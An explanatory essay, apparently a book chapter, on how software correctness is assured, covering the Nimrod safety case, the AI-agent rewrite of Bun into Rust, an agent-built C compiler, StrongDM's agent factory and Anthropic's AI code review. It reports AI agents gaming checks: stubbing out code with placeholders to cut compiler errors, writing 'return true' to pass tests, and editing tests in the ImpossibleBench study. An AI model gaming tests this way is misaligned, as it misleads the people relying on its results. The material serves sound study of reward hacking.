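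Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to versions made by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and a covariance replaces the variance:

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Developers should therefore look for a checker whose weaknesses differ from the author's. A new prompt or a fresh session with the same model is unlikely to provide one. A model from another developer is a better choice, provided it reviews well and someone has measured how much its misses overlap with the author's errors.

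Checkers that use different methods can be more independent. A reviewer may notice a wrong specification, which a proof checker can't detect, but may also be misled by a plausible explanation, which has no effect on a proof checker. Wheeler's second compiler also helps because it is unrelated to the first.

Sometimes only a person with different knowledge can catch an error. In the online shop, every agent that follows the written formula fails on voucher customers (θ = 1), whichever developer it comes from. A tax accountant could catch the error because they know the rule from a source other than the formula.

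Imperfect diversity is still worth having. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million to about 40. Judging by the published counts for each version, voting would have reduced it to about one if the versions had failed independently. Testers can also use disagreements between versions to decide where to look for failures without an oracle. In the example with 2% hard inputs, voting among three versions did not reduce the failure rate, but comparing two would expose half of each version's failures.

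A developer can claim credit only for the improvement that tests have shown. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that aviation requires. Confirming that two versions fail together only once in a billion hours would take as much testing time as confirming that failure rate for a single program.

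## The Nimrod safety case

Tests, proofs, reviews and development records each leave gaps, so someone has to explain why a particular combination of them is enough. In several British industries, the operator of a hazardous system must do this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft.

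### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, traces safety cases to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, which required them from nuclear operators. Most other industries still followed detailed rules that regulators wrote after accidents and struggled to keep up to date. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and let companies decide how to meet them. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to show themselves, as well as a regulator, that their platforms were safe. Safety cases became compulsory offshore in 1992 and for military aircraft in September 2002.

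A safety case has four parts. The claim is what its authors want people to believe, the evidence is what they have observed or measured, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The context states where and how people will use the system. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the method, warned that authors tend to present a lot of evidence and neglect the argument, so readers have to guess why a test report matters.

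Engineers usually draw the parts as linked boxes in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls a claim a "goal", a step of argument a "strategy" and an item of evidence a "solution". In five lines, an argument about fire in an aircraft might run:

- G1 (goal): A fire in the bay beside the fuel tank will not destroy the aircraft.
- C1 (context): The hot-air pipe in the bay is in use only while the engines start.
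- S1 (strategy): Argue that the aircraft's own equipment will put out any fire before it spreads.
- G2 (goal): The bay has a working fire detector and extinguisher.
- Sn1 (solution): Test records for the detector and extinguisher.

A critic can challenge any line separately. If the pipe is hot throughout the flight, C1 is false, and a test that assumed the aircraft was parked may no longer support G1.

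### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a tank had probably overflowed during refuelling. The fuel could have run back along the outside of the fuselage, entered a bay further aft and touched a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees.

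The manufacturer had created this danger in three stages. It fitted the pipe in about 1969, connected it to an extra cooling unit in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. In his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the loss "a pure technical failure", meaning that enemy fire played no part. According to the Military Aviation Authority's more precise description, if the fuel came from an overflow, the valve that released it and the pipe that ignited it were both working as designed. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, checking each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

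A safety case is meant to identify this kind of danger, and engineers had just finished one for the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave wrote that, with proper care, the people who prepared it would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

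BAE had listed the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe as Hazard H73, but left it "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were still open and 30% had no classification. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without having read any of them. The team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

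Two lines of the GSN example come from this safety case, and both were false. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the safety case stated that the pipe was in use only during engine start, when it ran throughout the flight to supply the cooling unit. The safety case also relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the bay, but the bay had neither detection nor suppression. It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year as early as 1988. The people who flew and serviced the aircraft could have corrected these errors, but they took no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

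The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, the open hazards were only unfinished paperwork and didn't need investigating. The assumption would also have made it easy to accept a false statement about an extinguisher, because the statement fit what they already believed.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought the whole military system had drifted into "paper safety". He listed a dozen common faults, several of which reinforced each other. Project teams hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and the consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices. They aimed to show compliance with a regulation, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. Auditors then checked that the team had followed the procedure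 but didn't assess the quality of the argument.

Lord Cullen had already heard much the same criticisms of railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective", and another witness complained that auditors chased paper trails. Cullen published his first report in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

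The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. AI agents could probably draft a document of the same length in a day, but drafting it faster would not have led anyone to look for an extinguisher on the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and what they were for. The armed forces or their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and keep them short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because an author describing how people manage risks has less reason to start by assuming the aircraft is safe. The ministry would have an independent airworthiness authority and a single register of risks for each type of aircraft.

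The government announced a new military aviation authority within two months of the Nimrod review (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI developers have borrowed the safety case method, reports that the Ministry of Defence considered renaming safety cases "risk cases" but rejected the change.

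The deeper faults have also persisted. In its manual, written years after the review, the Military Aviation Authority complains that safety cases are "all too often" collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. The authority is separate from the people who operate the aircraft, which is an improvement, but both still belong to the same ministry.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

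A defeater is a reason why evidence or a step in a safety case may fail to support its claim. A reviewer of the fire argument could have doubted the claim, because a duct had already ruptured on another Nimrod. They could also have doubted the evidence by asking whether anyone had seen the extinguisher. Or they could have accepted the evidence and doubted the inference, since an extinguisher that passes a ground test may act too slowly in the air.

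John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein built a method on this idea in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). Engineers list the defeaters for each claim, try to eliminate them, and report how many they have eliminated out of the total. This makes unfinished work easy to see, but a team can raise its score by listing trivial defeaters and eliminating them, and the total leaves out any defeater that nobody thought of.

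Bloomfield and Rushby go further in their method, Assurance 2.0. Engineers record each defeater and their answer to it in the safety case, just as they already log hazards. They may also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is *not* safe, and then try to refute it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses the result by the soundness of its logic, by probability, by how well it withstands challenge, and by the risks that remain. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the engineers have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they expect no new information to overturn the conclusion. Few real cases will have no doubts left, so somebody has to decide openly which ones are small enough to accept and which, like a possible fire beside a fuel tank, are not.

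The method also asks how strongly each item of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. One measure of this is

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ].

The evidence that reassured people about the Nimrod scores low on this measure. QinetiQ's representatives signed without reading the reports, so they would probably have signed whether or not the aircraft was safe. That makes the two probabilities nearly equal, so their ratio is about 1 and the signature's weight is about zero.

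The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were some evidence that its design was safe, but weaker evidence than people assumed. Suppose a safe design loses an aircraft to this kind of fire once in a million flying hours and an unsafe one once in 100,000. The chance that a fleet flies 100,000 hours without such a loss is 90% if the design is safe and 37% if it is unsafe, so that record is about 2.5 times as likely with a safe design. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still put the chance that the design is unsafe at 29%.

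It is harder to put a single number on confidence in a whole safety case. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) addresses how much confidence a case provides. Small doubts add up in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40% when the errors are independent and can reach 50% when they are not. Analysts have proposed more elaborate calculations, but Rushby (2017) reports that NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 of them by altering the inventors' own examples and found that all 12 could produce implausible results. A figure such as "97% confident" on a safety case therefore deserves suspicion, although estimating the doubt in each step may still help a team decide where to look next.

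These methods need someone who wants to find flaws. The Military Aviation Authority considers a capable challenger essential and notes that organisations often train people to write safety cases but forget to train anyone to criticise them. The Nimrod nominally had an independent challenger in QinetiQ, a separate company, but the ministry's team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. An independent checker is of little use if they don't read the work or can't delay the approval after finding a problem.

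### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version programming experiment with John Knight, doubts that better arguments would solve the problem. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and will usually find some. Leveson would instead have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, similarly writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep this bias out of a safety case.

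The Nimrod fits Leveson's description very well, and defenders of safety cases largely concede the point about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, for example, call the risk credible. They reject another common objection, that engineers write safety cases only after finishing a design, because good practice is to start early enough to change it. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase comes close to what Leveson asks for, but its quality depends on who writes it. A team already convinced that its aircraft is safe could write a weak countercase and easily refute it.

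Accident figures have not settled the debate over safety cases. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson singled out this sentence as the reason Leveson's paper had attracted so much attention. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules and governments tend to require safety cases where the danger is greatest. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which prompted the American debate, happened in US waters, where regulators did not require a safety case.

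In favour of safety cases, however, Zotov (2021) observes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have stopped since safety cases were introduced. Disasters on that scale were always rare, so their absence could be luck. If they had been happening about once every ten years, the chance of having none from 1992 to 2021 without any improvement would have been 5 or 6%. That makes a real improvement likely. But after Piper Alpha the offshore industry also got a new regulator and changed its equipment and emergency procedures, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of those changes.

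Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases, or most other safety activities, achieve. The same is true of aviation's list of objectives. Accidents are too rare to show quickly how well either approach works, but researchers could plant known flaws in a set of designs, give some reviewers a safety case and others only the underlying evidence, and count how many flaws each group found.

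## The Bun rewrite, judged by existing tests

Developers rarely write a safety case for ordinary software. They run the tests and release the program if it passes. In May 2026 an engineer relied mostly on test results when he replaced half a million lines of widely used code with a version written by AI agents.

Bun runs, builds and tests software written in JavaScript and the related language TypeScript. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He decided to try a pre-release version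 of Claude Fable 5 instead. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's model as well as his own work.

### Eleven days with up to 64 agents

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation with the same structure, so anyone who understood the old code could follow the new. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before translating the rest.

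Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that assigned tasks to agents. One agent did the task, two others looked for reasons the result was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning. In one case, they noticed that code that compiled cleanly would free the same memory twice.

| Stage | What decided whether the work was right |
|---|---|
| Translating each file | Two reviewing agents, using the Zig original and the guide |
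| Compiling | The Rust compiler, which at first reported about 16,000 errors |
| First runs | Whether each of Bun's commands worked without crashing |
| Testing on one machine | About 100 randomly chosen test files at a time |
| Testing on six platforms | The whole test suite; failing files fell from 972 to 23 in two days |
| Merging, on 14 May | A full pass, plus Sumner's own check that the tests were really running |

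The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. The compiler correctly reported fewer errors, but that no longer meant the translation was closer to working. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

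### An inherited oracle

On Linux, Bun's test suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same suite could test both the original and the rewrite.

This makes Bun a favourable case. Developers of most new software have to work out the right answer for every test, but here the answers were already available from a working program and an existing test suite. The agents could also consult the old source line by line. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix, who thinks that people who call the job simple for this reason are underrating it. Dix is right, but without those existing answers Sumner would have had much less reason to believe that the rewrite worked. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, thinks that anyone repeating the exercise would need an extremely robust test suite, an engineer who knows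 the code very well, and a large budget.

Passing an inherited test suite is mainly evidence that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations tested. Some of the expected results may be accidents of how the old program worked. One test fed Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory per level, so it read the whole file and failed the test. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests and that all of them eventually passed, so somebody presumably edited this one or changed the parser's behaviour.

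Editing it would have been reasonable. But Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics accused the team of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass. A count of skipped and deleted tests doesn't show whether that happened. An outsider could find out by running the original tests on the new version and investigating every failure.

Kelley (2026), Zig's creator, raises a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines that nobody had reviewed. He is not neutral, since his foundation lost a regular donation from Bun and the two teams had fallen out. He also overstates the lack of review, because two agents checked every line and Sumner read a lot of the code himself.

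The objection is still a good one, because a suite that missed rare memory errors in one version will probably miss equally rare errors in another. Part of the answer is that Sumner wasn't relying on the tests to find memory errors, since the Rust compiler checks for many of them separately. But translation creates new kinds of mistake, and developers tend to add tests for mistakes they have already found.

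### What came to light after the merge

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Zig, Bun's assertions ran in every build, but the Rust versions are left out of the builds that users receive. One of them also contained a step that registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading worked for developers testing a debug build and sometimes failed for users. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original code had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit, which evidently no test had reached.

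Two reviewing agents had read each of these lines. The author and the reviewers were all Claude, so they may well have misread the familiar-looking code in the same way, as Knight and Leveson's work on shared mistakes would suggest.

Anthropic's security reviewer, also built on Claude, has since examined the code 11 times. The team also runs fuzzers, which generate huge numbers of inputs and look for crashes. The fuzzers have run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 fixes. Kelley disputes Sumner's statement that the team was already fuzzing the Zig version, and says the team told him on calls that it wasn't. A third-party summary, Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists fixes for 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. Some of these issues may have been in Bun for years.

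There is less evidence from outside the company, but it is mostly favourable. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which hosts customers' applications, tested the new version on failures it had found in the old one, including database connections that stopped working after a pause. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer saying that the new version handled them perfectly. These tests came from problems Prisma had encountered itself, so they are better evidence than running Bun's test suite again, though Prisma also sells a service that runs on Bun.

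The first stable release came on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 tests added from the test suite for Node.js, the older program that Bun is designed to replace. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) reported another 202 fixed issues. These totals mix old bugs with new ones, so they don't measure how good the translation was.

One fix in version 1.4.1 was for a security weakness. When a program connected to a website, Bun could check the site's certificate against a name supplied in the request instead of the name in the web address. This was dangerous for applications that let users supply that name. Bun behaved the same way as one Node.js module, so a test that treated the module's behaviour as correct would have passed.

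Shortly before the release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* complained about repeated delays and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. It also went too far in arguing that the many "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes its memory checks, suggest that the rewrite has failed to deliver memory safety. Those blocks contain about 4% of the Rust code, and most are single lines that connect to C or C++ libraries. In Sumner's test of 2,000 consecutive builds, the rewrite's memory use levelled off at 609 MB, while the old version's reached 6,745 MB and was still growing.

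The team has since added a stricter kind of test for another translation, a tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors. The translated tool passes all 51,210 official checks, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for something so complex. The team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the new tool's error messages with the original's, down to the line and column. This is possible because the working original can supply the right answer for inputs that nobody has written a test for.

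### A C compiler checked against GCC

Three months before the Bun rewrite, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents a harder task: writing a C compiler from scratch, with no old source code to translate. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

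Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test "will solve the wrong problem". Compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He therefore used GCC, the established compiler, as an oracle. GCC compiled most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and recompiling some of them with GCC narrowed it down. Different agents could then work on different bugs.

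The tests left a lot out. Even with every optimisation switched on, the new compiler produced slower code than GCC with none. Its assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. On ordinary PCs, Linux needs start-up code of at most 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features.

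Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But Lattner thought that some design choices served to pass tests rather than to handle C in general. Carlini had a similar worry about autonomous projects, warning that people see the tests pass and assume the job is done "when this is rarely the case".

### StrongDM's software factory

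Bun's tests existed before its translation, and GCC existed decades before Carlini's compiler. StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, had no comparable test suite or older program to check its work against. In February 2026 its three-person AI team described a "software factory" in which people neither write nor review code. People write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores, and agents do the rest.

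Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes how the agents, when given a fixed set of tests to pass, wrote "return true", an instruction that reports success whatever the input. In software that decides whether to admit someone, that could let everybody in.

StrongDM responded by writing detailed scenarios of how customers would use the software and hiding them from the coding agents. An AI model judges how often customers would have got what they needed. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team uses purpose-built working replicas of services such as Slack, Jira and Okta, which manages logins. Tests against them can't damage the real services or run into their usage limits.

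Withholding the scenarios prevents the crudest cheating, since an agent can't write special cases for inputs it hasn't seen. But the Stanford article objects that the builder and the judge may have the same blind spots because they are the same kind of technology. The replicas add another risk. If an agent misunderstands how Okta reports an expired login and builds the mistake into both the replica and the product, the two will work together without errors until a customer connects the real Okta. The scenarios are the most independent part of the method, to the extent that people wrote them. StrongDM could check the replicas by sending a sample of requests to the real services and comparing the replies.

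### When the test becomes the target

Suppose one program in ten is faulty, and a test suite catches 95% of faulty programs and never fails a sound one. If an author who hasn't seen the tests submits a program that passes, the program has about a 0.6% chance of being faulty.

Now suppose an agent can see the tests and revises its program until they pass. Every program eventually passes, so passing no longer distinguishes sound programs from faulty ones. If the agent fixes half the faults that the tests reveal and hides the rest, about 5% of the finished programs are faulty. A second suite that the agent has never seen, and that also catches 95% of the remaining faults, would reduce this to about 0.3%. That benefit lasts only until a developer starts sending the second suite's failures back to the agent, which can then revise its programs to pass that suite too.

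Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. In *Trust Factory*, Beck complains more generally that AI coding tools satisfy "prompts, not purposes". To measure reward hacking, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). An agent that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed about three-quarters of one set of these tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the inputs they expected.

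Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them was a compromise, though agents can still write special cases to pass them. A strict instruction to stop when the tests contradict the task also reduced cheating, sometimes by a lot.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes how the company tested the model, also includes a test with impossible tasks. Rates from such tests are hard to compare between models because they depend on the wording of the instructions and on how obvious it is that the task can't be done. A low rate on impossible tasks also doesn't guarantee a low rate on ordinary difficult work. The placeholders in the Bun rewrite came from a later model than Opus 4.7, on a real project, after an instruction that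 its author had thought was clear.

### When passing tests is enough

Passing tests can justify confidence if people wrote the tests before the code and separately from it. The Bun rewrite largely meets this condition, except for any tests that changed during the translation. Carlini's compiler meets it for the established test suites and the comparison with GCC. StrongDM's method meets it only to the extent that people, or sources outside the factory, determined the scenarios and replicas.

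Some tests should also stay hidden from the agents until the end. Sumner's agents worked through the failures in the whole suite until none remained, so the final pass is weaker evidence than it looks. He could have set aside a random tenth of the test files, about 417, and run them once after the rest had passed. If none had failed, the 3/t bound would have put the failure rate among similar files below about 0.7%. Thirty failures would have shown that the agents had partly fitted their code to the visible tests.

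Developers also need to know what the tests cover. They can't tell from a total of 1.39 million checks which parts of the program the tests reached, or whether any test stored 300,000 long file names. If the program is a translation, developers can keep generating new inputs and comparing the two versions' outputs. For a new program with no reference version, they need another source of correct answers, such as a formal specification or a person who knows the subject.

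How much evidence a developer needs depends on how easily they can undo a failure. Sumner merged the Rust version in May, put it into Claude Code in June and made it the stable release in August, so each larger group of users got a version that a smaller group had already tried. A user whose project broke could go back to the last Zig version. But going back can't recover a password that went to the wrong server, so the certificate check needed stronger evidence than the colour of a help message. Most of what StrongDM sells needs stronger evidence for the same reason.

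## Code review at Anthropic

Before a change enters a company's shared code, a colleague of the author usually reads it. The author opens a pull request, which shows the change line by line, and the colleague comments, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. In the Bun rewrite, AI agents did most of this reading. Anthropic, which owns Bun, also uses an AI reviewer to read changes to its main codebase, and in June 2026 it published figures on how well this works.

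### What a second reader is for

Besides finding defects, code review spreads knowledge, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). An engineer who regularly reads colleagues' changes learns how the system fits together and can fix code that others wrote. Review also makes someone accountable for each change. GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, holds that the developer who clicks "Merge" is still accountable.

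*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that code review succeeded because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines of code in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

### Eight times as much to read

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. This figure overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fair measure of how much code there is to review. If engineers spent as much time on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention.

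Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a change used to take four hours to write and one to review, an agent that writes it instantly makes the process only five times faster.

The company responded by building a reviewer out of several Claude agents, though approving changes is "still a human call". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a product announcement, reports that 16% of pull requests got substantive review comments before the company began running the tool on nearly all of them, and 54% did afterward. These figures don't measure how many bugs were caught, and they come from the company that sells the tool. Still, the 16% means that about five in six changes had gone through without a substantive comment, though some presumably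 needed none.

### A third of the bugs

Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users.

A third is better than it sounds, because these bugs had already got past whatever reviews and tests Anthropic used at the time. The AI reviewer would have caught them in addition to the bugs people caught. But the figure doesn't justify replacing human reviewers, because the bugs they caught never caused an incident and so aren't in the sample. If people catch 80 bugs out of 100, and the AI reviewer would catch 7 of the other 20 but only 40 of the 80, then using both would catch 87 bugs, while using the AI reviewer alone would catch 47.

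The other two thirds would have reached users anyway. Anthropic doesn't say what those bugs had in common, which matters for deciding what to do about them. A better model might catch some. Others may appear only when several services interact under load, and a reviewer reading a single change is unlikely to see those.

If the number of incident-causing bugs per line stayed the same, eight times as much code would still contain more than five times as many of these bugs as before, even after the reviewer caught a third of them. The reviewer would have to catch seven in eight to keep the number from rising. Claude may well write fewer such bugs per line than people did, but Anthropic's essay doesn't include an incident rate that would show this.

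The analysis also covers older code that Anthropic credits to its engineers, whereas Claude now writes most of the code. A Claude reviewer might catch a third of the bugs that people overlooked but a smaller share of the bugs in Claude's code, since models from one family tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic could repeat the analysis on incidents from 2026 and report the results separately for code written by people and by Claude.

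### A bug that passed every check

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it instead cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's postmortem, the change had passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of test, automated verification, and use by the company's staff. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

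Anthropic then ran its reviewer on the offending changes again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This suggests that the share of bugs caught will rise as models improve. However, Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it all the relevant code repositories, and Anthropic was still adding support for extra repositories to the live tool. A retrospective test can therefore overstate a reviewer's performance by giving it context that it would have lacked during the original review. Anthropic doesn't say how much context the reviewer had in the June analysis.

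### False alarms and silence

The June essay doesn't give a rate of false alarms, and a catch rate means little without one, because a reviewer that objected to every line would catch every bug. The AI Corner, a newsletter, repeats an earlier claim by Anthropic that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The true share could be higher, because a busy engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. This is more likely when there are many comments, and the tool raised an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines.

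Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) suggests how large the gap might be. Kodus sells AI code review, and only a third of the 180,739 suggestions its tool made ended up in the code. Many of the rest may have been correct but too minor to act on, so the true rate of false alarms is probably above 1% but well below two thirds.

A different problem arises when the AI reviewer has no real comments. Gergely hears from developers that some colleagues then simply approve the change. At a company where this happens, the tool is in effect approving changes, even if the rules reserve that decision for people. Cloudflare officially lets its AI reviewers approve clean code and block changes with serious problems.

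### Claude's verdict on Claude

Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by Claude, was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction.

This definition misses errors that nobody noticed at the time. The agent that wrote the online shop's voucher routine would have been counted as successful, because its user asked for a formula, got it and had no complaint. A judge from the same model family as the agent is also likely to find the agent's mistakes plausible.

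Anthropic also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. Better code could explain this trend, but it could also arise if engineers had eight times as much code to review and checked it less closely.

Anthropic did check the judge it used for another of its measures. Besides research sessions in which a person had taken a detour, it tested 127 moments at which the person had chosen well. In those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it evidently didn't favour Claude regardless of the facts. The essay describes no such check for session success. Anthropic could easily run one by having engineers grade a random sample of sessions without seeing Claude's verdict, then check a month later whether the code had held up.

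Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge whether other engineers can understand Claude's code and build on it. Many employees think the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though the company acknowledges that they don't all agree. A highlighted summary in the same essay omits this qualification and presents parity as a fact. Engineers are the right people to ask, provided they still read the code, but Anthropic doesn't say how many it asked or whether they knew which code Claude had written.

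### 802 developers at another company

The best outside evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), in which He, Agarwal and colleagues studied 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
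|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

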